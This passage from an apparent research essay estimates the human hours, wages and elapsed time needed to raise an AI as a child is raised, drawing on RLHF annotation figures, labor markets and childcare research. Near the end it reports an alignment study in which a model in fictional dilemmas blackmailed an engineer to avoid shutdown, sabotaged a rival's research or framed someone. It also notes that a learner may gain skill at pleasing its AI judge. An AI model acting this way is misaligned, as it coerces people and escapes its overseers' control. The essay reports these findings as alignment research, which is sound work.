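Foster care is much cheaper than any staffed arrangement because the state does not buy the family's time by the hour. The Texas rate of $83.29 a day comes to $3.47 an hour over 24 hours, and Gautham and Folbre note that American reimbursement rates for foster parents do not explicitly consider the value of the parents' time. If a developer could find families who wanted to raise an AI on similar terms for reasons other than the pay, the price would be closer to $300,000 than to $2 million.

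### Costs the hourly wage leaves out

Supervision is the easiest of the missing costs to estimate. Managers of preschools and daycare centers earned an average of $64,800 a year in May 2025, so one full-time manager for ten years would add $648,000 before benefits. Sharing the manager across ten upbringings would reduce that to $64,800 per upbringing. Filling the job may be harder than paying for it, since 19% of England's children's homes had no registered manager in post in March 2025.

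Staff turnover is harder to price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 160,200 openings for American childcare workers each year from 2024 to 2034, all of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Dividing that by the 518,910 childcare workers in the bureau's wage survey gives 31% a year, which overstates turnover because the survey omits the self-employed and private household workers, while the projection includes them. If one in five left each year, a team of five would lose ten people in ten years, and the AI would have had fifteen caregivers. The developer could estimate the cost of recruiting ten replacements, but nobody yet knows how losing ten people it knew would affect the AI.

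High spending does not prevent such losses. Among children in English homes, 14% had lived in three or more homes within the previous twelve months. Folbre argues that paid care is an imperfect substitute for a parent's, because a parent's long attachment to one child and knowledge of that child make the care more effective. She adds that market wages understate the value of care, partly because so many people provide it for free. A developer hiring five people can still pay the going rate, but her argument is a reason not to take a low rate as a sign that the work is easy to replace.

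There is no usable estimate of what it would cost to select and train the caregivers. A nursery can hire someone with an ordinary childcare qualification, but a developer would be choosing people whose habits and values the AI might acquire, and no profession yet trains caregivers for that. Recruiting trained staff to care for children is already difficult. In 2024, almost one in three children's homes in England often or always turned away children with complex needs because they had trouble recruiting such staff.

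There is no usable estimate for a robot body or a virtual home either. The price would depend on which senses the AI's social instincts required. An AI that needed only a voice and a camera might need a few thousand dollars of equipment. One that had to be carried, fed or hugged would need a body, which somebody would have to design, repair and perhaps enlarge as the AI grew up.

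## How much human labor goes into alignment feedback

OpenAI used about 20,000 hours of human feedback to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Meta probably used between 71,000 and 236,000 hours for Llama 2 in 2023. A large developer today may buy between 100,000 and 4 million hours a year. The range is wide because developers also pay people to teach their models skills such as coding and accounting, and there seem to be no public figures on how they divide the money.

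### Turning labels into hours

Developers usually publish how many judgments they collected, but seldom how long people spent on them. A rough conversion is:

hours = published labels × annotators per label × minutes per judgment ÷ 60 ÷ share of judgments kept

The time each comparison takes depends mostly on how much the annotators have to read. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), which tests how well models follow instructions, spent about three minutes comparing two answers. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent about seven minutes (419 seconds) per comparison, because the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long. This average excludes extreme times to limit the effect of breaks.

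Some datasets need several people per comparison because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each pair of answers, and the published score is the average of the three scores that agreed most. Published counts also leave out some judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 judgments, or 16%, for reasons such as failed attention checks.

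Suppose a developer publishes 10,000 comparisons and each judgment takes five minutes. The work takes 833 hours with one annotator per comparison, or nearly 3,000 hours with three annotators per comparison and 16% of the judgments discarded. Training the annotators and checking their work would add more.

### Feedback datasets from 2017 to 2023

RLHF began with tasks that a person could judge at a glance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated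 about $36 for five hours of labor at the US minimum wage and about $25 for computing, so labor made up about 60% of the total.

Text takes longer to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which they say took "thousands of labeler hours". Each comparison took a little under two minutes if the total was 2,000 hours, or between four and five minutes if it was 5,000. Annotators spent part of that time writing down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which helped to expose ambiguous wording. They then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better.

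The project also required work that produced few or no new labels. Annotators went through paid training, and 10 to 20% of their questions came from a shared pool that let the researchers compare their answers. The researchers made many comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with annotators on video calls. They did not publish their total hours. Taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but would have tripled the labor, so the researchers usually asked only one annotator and spent their budget on more comparisons.

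InstructGPT is the best case for checking the conversion between labels and hours, because OpenAI published both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who supplied example answers for 14,378 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 51,094, counting both training and validation data.

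OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives the time spent on the 51,094 rankings as about 20,000 hours. An estimate based on pairs of answers ranges from 15,000 to 307,000 hours. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which form 6 to 36 pairs, so the rankings contain between 307,000 and 1.8 million comparisons, at three to ten minutes each. The high estimate is far too high because someone who ranks nine answers reads each of them once, instead of rereading them for each of the 36 pairs.

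Dividing 20,000 hours by all 65,472 prompts gives about 18 minutes each. This is approximate because the hours may include time the contractors spent testing the finished models, and because OpenAI made several training examples from some of the contractors' instructions. The contractors averaged 500 hours each, about three months of full-time work. Their total was about two-thirds of the 29,300 caregiver hours in the central estimate for a child.

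*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger collection of 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta gathered in conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a message, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. At an assumed 3 to 10 minutes per comparison, the work would have taken between 70,900 and 236,300 hours.

Three minutes is probably close to the minimum for one comparison. The average answer was 234 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so two answers came to about 350 words, which take a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. The annotator also had to think of a message, type it and choose between the answers. Ten minutes would leave time to check facts or reread earlier parts of the conversation.

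Meta's annotators also wrote 27,540 example prompts and answers. If each took half an hour, these would add about 13,800 hours. Meta stopped there because the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, which suggested that people's time was better spent on comparisons.

| System | Human judgments | Time per judgment | Hours | Where the hours come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games (2017) | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task | 3 to 5 seconds | 0.5 to 5 per task | Reported by Christiano and colleagues |
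| Reddit summaries (2020) | 64,832 comparisons | about 2 to 5 minutes | 2,000 to 5,000 | Assumed from "thousands" |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 65,472 prompts with rankings or written answers | about 18 minutes | 20,000 | Reported by OpenAI |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | 3 to 10 minutes | 70,900 to 236,300 | Assumed minutes |

Meta collected the Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a newsletter article by someone who had bought such data for an AI company, counts 14 stages. If each stage lasted a week, between 127 and 422 people working full time could have made all the comparisons in 14 weeks. Working in batches also let Meta collect fresh comparisons from each new version of the AI, which it needed because a reward model becomes less accurate when the AI starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained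 on.

### What developers pay now

In early 2026, AI trainers earned an average of about $31 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, which draws on job listings. Generalists who rank answers for quality earned $12 to $25, a range that includes the $16.82 median wage of an American childcare worker. People who write and evaluate prompts in a particular subject or language earned $25 to $53, and experts such as doctors and lawyers earned $75 to $200 or more. Academic projects pay at the low end. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, collected 31,250 ratings and comparisons at an average of $15 an hour.

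At generalist rates, the comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost between $1.1 million (70,900 hours at $15) and $5.9 million (236,300 hours at $25) in wages. The total bill would have been higher, because developers usually buy through a company that recruits and manages the annotators. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. At $31 an hour, that sum would buy only about 16,000 hours, even if all of it went to annotators.

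The whole market is far larger. Mercor advertises payouts of more than $4 million a day. At its average rate of $90 an hour, the specialist price used earlier, that comes to about 44,000 hours a day, or 5,600 people working eight hours each. If Mercor pays that much every day of the year, its contractors work about 16 million hours annually for nearly $1.5 billion.

This calculation could easily understate the hours, because an average of contracted rates may give a surgeon hired for 20 hours the same weight as a generalist hired for 500. If the average hour cost $31, Mercor's payouts would pay for 129,000 hours a day.

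Mercor has large competitors. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Surge AI takes in close to $1 billion a year. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but several developers stopped using it after their rival Meta absorbed most of it. These figures include the companies' own costs and profits. If Surge pays 60% of its revenue to workers, it buys between 6.7 million hours of work a year at $90 an hour and 19 million at $31.

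OpenAI's own budget is harder to establish. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's internal forecasts put spending on training data at $500 million "this year" and $200 million a year toward the end of the decade.

The $500 million probably comes from a forecast made in 2024, so it is probably not a figure for 2026. The forecast put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion, but according to financial documents described by TechSpot, the company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. A forecast made in 2026 is unlikely to have been so wrong about the previous year. PC Gamer also does not explain what "training data" covers. It could include licenses for books and news archives as well as payments for human work.

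The $500 million is small compared with OpenAI's other costs, whichever year it belongs to. It would be about 6% of the $7.81 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). If OpenAI still spent $500 million on data that year, that would be 1% of its computing bill, whereas in the Atari experiments of 2017, people cost more than computers.

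### How much of this work is alignment feedback

Much of this money pays for work that has little to do with how a model treats people. The same companies sell both alignment feedback, which teaches a model how to behave, and training in subjects such as accounting. Someone who compares two replies to a grieving user is giving alignment feedback, but an accountant who writes a tax problem and its correct solution is not.

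Most of the work that Kourabi and Patel describe teaches skills. Experts design tasks, write solutions and specify how to score a model's attempts. Software developers build the training environments in which the model practices, such as imitation shopping sites. These sites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Coding environments are in the highest demand. Mercor also showcases tests of professional skills in law, accounting, banking and engineering, including 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys wrote. Kourabi and Patel do mention some alignment work, noting that the consumer version of ChatGPT also receives training aimed specifically at its behavior.

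Many jobs belong to both categories. A doctor writing a scoring guide for answers to a user with chest pain might award points for recognizing a possible heart attack, which takes medical skill, and for plainly telling the frightened user to call an ambulance, which is good conduct. The doctor would bill for the guide as a whole. Ordinary comparisons also mix the two, since an annotator may prefer an answer because it is correct, kind or short.

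Lambert argues that RLHF has drifted from its original aim of matching human preferences toward making models effective. But moral questions were rare even in the InstructGPT data. According to Ouyang and colleagues, annotators marked only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgment, and 7.7% as requests for an opinion. If the hours were divided in the same proportions, about 220 of the 20,000 went to moral questions. This understates the alignment feedback, because annotators also rewarded honesty and tact in answers about other subjects, but it shows how little of the effort dealt directly with the matters on which parents try to guide a child.

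No developer seems to have published a breakdown. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training, and vendors' contracts often forbid buyers to release the data they bought. Any estimate therefore has to rest on assumptions. The table below starts from a data budget of $500 million for one large developer and varies three assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
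|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget that reaches workers | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of their pay that goes to alignment feedback | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Average hourly pay | $90 | $50 | $31 |
| Spending on alignment feedback | $10 million | $45 million | $120 million |
| **Hours a year** | **111,000** | **900,000** | **3.9 million** |

The share that goes to alignment feedback is the least certain figure and matters most, because it changes the answer by a factor of six. A share of 5% fits the emphasis on coding and professional tasks in vendors' public descriptions, though those descriptions may reflect what vendors most want to advertise. A share of 30% would mean that developers still buy large numbers of general comparisons for their chatbots. The low total of 111,000 hours falls within the range for Llama 2, so it is believable for a developer with far more money and products than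 Meta's team had in 2023. The high total would require more than 2,000 people working full time.

If the same 5 to 30% of Mercor's 44,000 hours a day goes to alignment feedback, that is 2,200 to 13,300 hours a day. Those hours serve several customers, so the total can't be attributed to any one model.

### Work that label counts leave out

Somebody has to decide what good behavior is before annotators can reward it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions telling annotators how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and kept revising them as confusing cases came up. Developers now also write general principles for their models' behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A page of these principles may take well-paid staff many hours of argument and produce no labels, but it can affect every later judgment by people or AI systems.

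Other people look for bad behavior. Testers try to provoke harmful answers, and researchers read transcripts to find out what a model did and why. Label counts include only a little of this work. For example, Meta told the annotators who judged Llama 2's safety to focus on prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, so some of its 1.4 million comparisons were also tests.

There are no good public totals for these jobs, but even a modest team would change the estimates. Fifty people employed full time by a developer to write principles, test models and read transcripts would work about 90,000 hours a year, at 1,800 hours each. That is more than four times the labor behind InstructGPT. It would nearly double the low estimate above but add only a tenth to the middle one.

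Users also provide unpaid judgments. As Lambert notes, ChatGPT sometimes has users choose the better of two answers, and many products have buttons for approval and disapproval. TechSpot reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If one in a thousand spent 30 seconds a week comparing two answers, that would total 7,500 hours a week, or 390,000 a year. These rates are invented to show that even a rarely used feature can collect more human time than a paid project. Users' judgments are probably less careful than annotators', since a user in the middle of a task has no instructions and little reason to read both answers closely.

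### How far AI labels have replaced human ones

AI feedback has reduced demand for human work unevenly, starting with written examples. Shortly after Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, Interconnects reported that the best models were more reliable than people at writing answers to all but the most specialized requests. Developers kept buying human comparisons. Thomas Scialom, who led this stage of training at Meta, said he would spend his entire data budget on comparisons and RLHF rather than written examples.

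Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have stronger reasons to use AI labels, because human data is expensive and the vendors favor large, well-known customers. Interconnects also notes that academics have put great effort into replacing human judges with language models, mainly to save time and money. Lambert finds that very few open models come with human preference data and an account of how people produced it, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the best example. This scarcity is consistent with heavy use of AI labels but doesn't show how heavy that use is, because a developer may have bought human comparisons under a contract that keeps them secret.

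Some preference data can be made without a human or AI judge. To teach a model to follow instructions, a developer can ask it to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, then ask again without mentioning lowercase. A simple program can confirm that the first answer follows the instruction and the second does not, so the first becomes the preferred answer and the second the rejected one. The only cost is computing. In mathematics, a correct and an incorrect solution can be paired in the same way. Lambert reports that in narrow domains like these, automatic pairs can work better than judgments of quality. They are less useful for teaching tact or kindness, which a simple program can't check.

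AI can also help produce more feedback from the same amount of human work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators compared two answers and marked the passages they liked and disliked. This took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for a comparison alone. A language model then rewrote each passage they disliked, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the text it replaced. One session produced 10.4 pairs on average, so each pair took about 44 seconds of human time. At that rate, a million pairs would take about 12,000 hours of human work, compared with 116,000 hours if people made every comparison separately and no human time if an AI did all the judging.

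## Where the shortfall lies: hours, money, elapsed time and continuity

Large AI developers already buy enough human time for many upbringings, and OpenAI could pay for twenty with about 0.1% of the computing budget it expected for 2026. Elapsed time is harder to provide. If an AI learns much faster than a person but has to spend thousands of hours with people at their pace, those hours take up most of its training time. Annotators also don't get to know one learner over the years the way a caregiver does.

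### Total hours

The feedback for InstructGPT in 2022 took about a third fewer hours than the 29,300 caregiver hours in the central estimate for a child. A year later, Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 probably took between 70,900 and 236,300 hours, or 2.4 to 8 times that estimate. Even the lower figure exceeds the 49,400 hours that an only child may receive, and it falls short only of the 87,660 hours needed if someone has to be on duty day and night.

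The market has grown a great deal since then. At $90 an hour, Mercor's daily payouts buy about 44,000 hours of work, or one and a half childhoods. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) supplied about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the work teaches professional skills. If 5 to 30% of it is alignment feedback, Mercor's contractors would take 2 to 13 days to provide one childhood's worth, 29,300 hours.

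### Money

The wage bill for raising an AI is:

cost = attempts × hours × wage

Twenty attempts at an upbringing, including those that fail, would take 29,300 hours each. At $90 an hour, the caregivers' wages would total $52.7 million, about 0.1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported. Part of that $50 billion pays for serving users, but even if only a tenth went to training, the wages would equal about 1% of the training budget.

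The cost would stay small for such a company under other assumptions. Twenty upbringings would cost $12.8 million with childcare workers at $21.90 an hour, including benefits. With specialists on duty day and night, they would cost $158 million, or 0.3% of the computing budget. At the central estimate and $90 an hour, caregivers for about 190 AIs would cost OpenAI 1% of that budget. But a university group with $5 million would spend more than half of it on one upbringing by specialists.

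The developer would also need computers to run the AI during those hours. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed, once programmers had spent a few years making it efficient. He noted that eight data-center chips rented for less than $10 an hour. At $10 an hour, running the AI for 29,300 hours would cost $293,000, about a ninth of the specialists' pay.

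That estimate may be far too low. Byrnes reports an objection from Jacob Cannell, who thinks training would take about 1,000 chips because of the memory required. At the same rental price per chip, 29,300 hours would cost $36.6 million. Twenty upbringings would cost $733 million, or less if the chips could run several AIs at once. That is still only 1.5% of $50 billion, but most of it would pay for time when the chips were idle because people had yet to respond.

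### Elapsed time

Byrnes's argument about time starts from hardware speed. A chip can switch about every half a nanosecond, while most operations in a neuron are accurate to perhaps five milliseconds, so the chip is roughly ten million times faster. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at getting many parts to work at once, the AI would still go through the same amount of experience 1,000 times faster than a human. Twenty years of experience would take about a week, and ten years less than four days.

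Caregivers can't talk or play 1,000 times faster. If the training procedure requires thousands of hours of live interaction, Byrnes argues, those hours will dominate the training time. For one upbringing:

elapsed time = (total experience − live hours) ÷ speedup + live hours

If 5,000 of the 87,660 hours in ten years are live and the speedup is 1,000, the AI gets through the other 82,660 in about three and a half days. The live hours take 208 days, even if caregivers work in shifts around the clock. If all 29,300 caregiver hours had to be live, they would take three years and four months on the same schedule. A speedup of a million instead of 1,000 would save only a few days in either case.

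The AI would have to slow down or stop whenever it waited for someone. If it kept running at full speed, then from its point of view a three-second pause in a conversation would last 50 minutes, and a caregiver who went home for sixteen hours would be away for nearly two years.

### Failed attempts and rival developers

Every failed attempt adds a delay, and Byrnes expects that developers may need many rounds of training before they get the AI they want. Twenty upbringings in a row would take more than eleven years with 5,000 live hours each, compared with 73 days with no live hours.

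More money would help only partly. A developer could hire twenty teams and raise twenty AIs at once, which would take seven months and cost the same in wages as raising them one after another. But all twenty might share a mistake that raising the first alone would have revealed. Turing's plan of teaching one child machine at a time would avoid that risk. Raising the AIs in five rounds of four would be a compromise, and would take nearly three years.

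New designs cause further delay. If a developer releases a new design every six months and has to raise each one from the beginning, a seven-month upbringing would end a month after the next design appeared, and six newer designs would appear during an upbringing of three years and four months.

A developer that skipped the upbringing would have a finished AI much sooner. Byrnes worries that teams raising their AIs in families would be at a strong competitive disadvantage to teams that believed, rightly or wrongly, that they didn't need to. In the 208 days that one team spent on live interaction, a rival could complete 57 ten-year trainings one after another. The rival would keep this lead even if its AI later turned out to be dangerous. Byrnes concludes that developers should look for any way to reduce live interaction and still produce an AI with prosocial motives.

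How much the delay matters commercially depends on what else takes time. If both developers also need two years to test their AIs and turn them into products, seven months of live interaction lengthens the project by about 30%. That is a serious handicap in a close race, but a developer with a year's lead would still be ahead. A law requiring every developer to give its AI an upbringing would remove the disadvantage, at least among developers that obeyed it.

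### How far the delay depends on the assumptions

The speedup of 1,000 is very uncertain. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from 2024, explains why we can't infer an AI's thinking speed from a chip's clock rate. A language model passes data through many layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. On the chips of that time, an efficient matrix multiplication, the main operation in each layer, took about 100 microseconds. A large model needed about 200 of them in sequence for each token, so it could produce about 50 tokens a second. A comment on the essay puts that at 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one word a second for a fast typist.

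The same figures give a rough idea of the difficulty, although chips have improved since 2024 and a brain-like AI would not work like a language model. If each five-millisecond step in the brain required one efficient matrix multiplication, the speedup would be 50. To reach 1,000, the chip would have to finish each step in five microseconds. According to the essay, an A100, a common AI chip, needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication. An engineer who designs such systems replied that special-purpose hardware could run a million times faster than the brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, a newer chip.

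Byrnes says that the true speedup could be much lower or higher than 1,000, but his argument also holds at a much smaller one. With 5,000 live hours, live interaction takes longer than the rest of the training at any speedup above 17, and with 29,300 live hours, at any speedup above 2. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses a speedup of 10, at which thirty years of experience would take three years. At that speed, ten years of experience would take one year, and 5,000 live hours would extend that to a year and a half.

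There could also be fewer live hours than caregiver hours. A child often plays on the floor while a parent cooks, and an AI in the same position could play by itself at full speed until it needed someone. The 12,200 caregiver hours of active care also count twice the hours when both parents are with the child. If fathers gave active care only when mothers were doing so too, the child would get 7,600 hours of it. If only active care had to be live, the live part of the upbringing would take between 10 and 17 months, depending on the overlap, instead of 40. Overlap wouldn't save the developer money, since it would have to pay both caregivers.

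Some children learn words with much less conversation. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal Maya infants in southern Mexico, who spend most of the day in a sling on their mother's back. An earlier study estimated that Tseltal children under 3 hear 3.6 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes of speech meant for others. Foushee and Srinivasan showed infants two pictures at a time, had the caregiver name one and tracked where the infant looked. Of 21 infants with an average age of 11 months, 17 tended to look longer at a picture when the caregiver named it. Infants also recognized greetings that adults use only with one another, which they could have learned only by overhearing.

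*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* gives a similar rate for the Shipibo-Konibo of the Peruvian Amazon, whose children hear 3.9 minutes an hour of speech directed at them, only 2.1 of them from adults. For a child awake twelve hours a day, the Tseltal rate adds up to about 2,650 hours in ten years, and the Shipibo-Konibo rate for speech from adults to about 1,530. Delivered around the clock, that much speech would take 110 and 64 days respectively.

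These totals are probably too low for a whole childhood, because Tseltal adults speak to children more once the children can walk and talk. Being carried all day is also a form of contact, and an AI may need something like it. The experiments tested whether infants knew words, not whether they had learned to care about other people. Foushee and Srinivasan also acknowledge that studies of children's everyday surroundings have linked vocabulary growth to how much speech is directed at a child, but not to how much the child could overhear.

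Byrnes is more optimistic about learning without conversation. He suspects that people learn social behavior mostly by watching others and less by interacting with them. One reason is that anthropologists find deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures. An AI could watch recordings of people at high speed. But he doesn't think developers could leave out interaction entirely. Even 720 live hours, one-fortieth of the central estimate, would take a month of nonstop interaction. Holding conversations in parallel and merging what the AI learned from them might shorten that.

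Developers may also not need to raise every generation from the beginning. A brain-like AI would go on learning after its childhood, so a developer could improve an AI it had already raised. This would work best if the new version kept the same internal structure, so that it could still use what the old one had learned. A developer that wanted to change the learning algorithm or the social instincts would probably have to start again, and those are the parts it would most want to change after a failed attempt.

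Stopping bad attempts early would help more. If nineteen attempts failed and the developer could recognize each failure after a tenth of the upbringing, all twenty attempts would take as long as 2.9 complete upbringings. At 5,000 live hours per upbringing, that is about 20 months instead of eleven years. But some faults may not appear until the AI is more capable, and Byrnes doubts that testing an AI in a closed environment would be enough to show that it was safe.

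The table varies the live hours and the speedup. It assumes ten years of experience, one caregiver at a time, shifts around the clock and pay of $90 an hour.

| Live hours per upbringing | Wages for 20 upbringings | One upbringing at a speedup of 10 | At a speedup of 50 | At a speedup of 1,000 | 20 in a row at a speedup of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 365 days | 73 days | 4 days | 73 days |
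| 1,530 (speech from Shipibo-Konibo adults) | $2.8 million | 423 days | 136 days | 67 days | 3.7 years |
| 5,000 | $9.0 million | 553 days | 277 days | 212 days | 11.6 years |
| 12,200 (active care) | $22.0 million | 823 days | 571 days | 511 days | 28 years |
| 29,300 (central estimate) | $52.7 million | 1,464 days | 1,269 days | 1,223 days | 67 years |

Wages are small for a large developer in every row of the table. Whether the delay is also small depends on the number of live hours and the speedup. With 1,530 live hours and a speedup of 10, live interaction adds only 16% to training that already takes a year, and few developers would skip an upbringing to avoid that delay. At a speedup of 50, the same live hours nearly double the training time. With 5,000 live hours or more, the delay is at least six months at every speedup in the table.

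### Continuity of contact

A caregiver who has known a child for six years can often tell tiredness from defiance and notices when a habit changes. An annotator judges one conversation or a pair of answers without knowing how the model behaved a month ago. The model can't learn to recognize the annotator either, even one who judges its answers for ten years, because the developer pools everyone's choices to fit one reward model.

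Few annotators stay for anything like ten years. The labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, or about 1,500 hours a year. In the central estimate, each of two parents also averages nearly 1,500 hours a year, but does so for ten years with the same child. The survey recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so they may not be typical. It also measured time with an employer, who may move people between projects and models.

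Many people do this work in their spare time. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) surveyed about 900 annotators on the platform Outlier and found that more than half worked fewer than 20 hours a week, and 94% had other work, studies or family duties. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Mercor was paying more than $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That averages about $470 a week each, or five hours' work at $90 an hour.

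Projects can also end without much notice. Contractors on Musen, a Mercor project that analyzed videos for platforms such as Instagram, expected it to last until December 2025. They reported pauses and cuts to their promised hours, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, and one called it all very sudden. Others stay longer. Futurism mentions a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months. No developer seems to publish how long annotators work on a particular model.

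Some evidence, mostly from institutions, suggests that continuity matters to children. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review, describes a 1999 study of a Romanian institution by Smyke, Dumitrescu and Zeanah. They compared children in an ordinary unit with children in a pilot unit where fewer adults looked after each child, and with children who had never lived in an institution. Reactive attachment disorder, a condition in which a child doesn't form normal bonds with caregivers, was more common in the ordinary unit than in either other group. Children whom a caregiver called a favorite also had lower rates of attachment disorders, which suggests that one person's special interest can help even where many adults share the work.

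Institutions in Kazakhstan tried a similar change, replacing groups of nine to twelve changing caregivers with fewer, steadier ones. Most of the children who spent enough of their early months in the new wards grew substantially better, according to *Case report: Improving quality of care in Kazakhstan institutions*. But only a few infants had the full benefit of the change, the project had no proper controls, and the staff changed other things at the same time. Many such programs also make several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children*, a review of these programs, lists care from one main caregiver alongside smaller groups and undistracted "family time".

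Continuity is possible with more than two caregivers. Mbendjele children have 15 to 20, but they live among the same people from day to day. A developer could copy that arrangement with a stable team, although working around the clock would divide the AI's time among more people. Five people sharing 29,300 live hours over three years and four months would each spend about 5,900 hours with the AI, compared with 14,650 for each of two parents who split the hours equally.

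However, a faster upbringing gives caregivers less time to leave. If one in five left each year, two or three of the original five would probably still be there after three years and four months. After ten years, there would be a 43% chance that at least one remained. The developer could improve these odds by paying each caregiver who stayed a bonus of $100,000 a year. This would add at most $1.7 million to an upbringing of three years and four months, though some caregivers would still fall ill, move away or decide to quit.

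## Using AI systems as caregivers

An AI system could judge a learner's behavior, write the material it learns from, or talk with it as a parent would. An AI caregiver that remembered the learner would cost about $7 an hour at plausible prices, and 29,300 hours of conversation with it would take less than three months of calendar time. People would still have to decide what the caregiver should teach and check that it did so. This work might take far fewer hours than raising the learner themselves, or it might take more, depending on how hard the caregiver is to check.

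### Judging behavior against written principles

AI feedback is already routine. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced its best-known form, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft in light of a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. A model also compares answers in place of human annotators. As Drechsler and Plump note, the model uses the principles to produce these preferences as well as the critiques and revisions.

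Suppose a model costs $5 for every million tokens it reads and $25 for every million it writes. Judging one comparison might take 3,000 tokens of reading (the principles, prompt and answers) and 200 tokens of written reasoning, which would cost 2 cents. At that price, judging the comparisons for Llama 2 would cost $28,000, instead of at least $1.1 million in annotators' wages.

An AI judge can teach a learner something it could not do before. In *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a small language model told 331,200 short stories, and a larger model scored each one from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these scores with a bonus for length. A model that had read 90 million words before this training scored higher after it than a model that had read 500 million words and had no such training. But the same judge gave the rewards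 and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may be skill at getting high scores from that judge. The training changed results little on most independent language tests, although the model that had read the most got better at keeping track of characters and objects (from 30.3% to 33.1%).

The learner also needs to have read enough beforehand. A model that had read only 20 million words scored close to zero even after its storytelling training. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly poor result for a model that had read 10 million words of talk between children and caregivers. After training with rewards based on another model's ratings of its replies, it became slightly worse at telling a child's real reply from a random one (its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 60.6%).

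These studies concern language rather than values, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) deals with conduct. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and used an AI judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on those transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of their RLHF reward model gave even worse results. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

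### Writing the material the learner grows up on

Kutasov and colleagues got much better results when they changed what the training text said about the reasons for good behavior. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to reject deception, and then removed those instructions before training. The new answers included the model's reasons for declining to cheat or blackmail.

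| Training text | Tokens | Misconduct in the three kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
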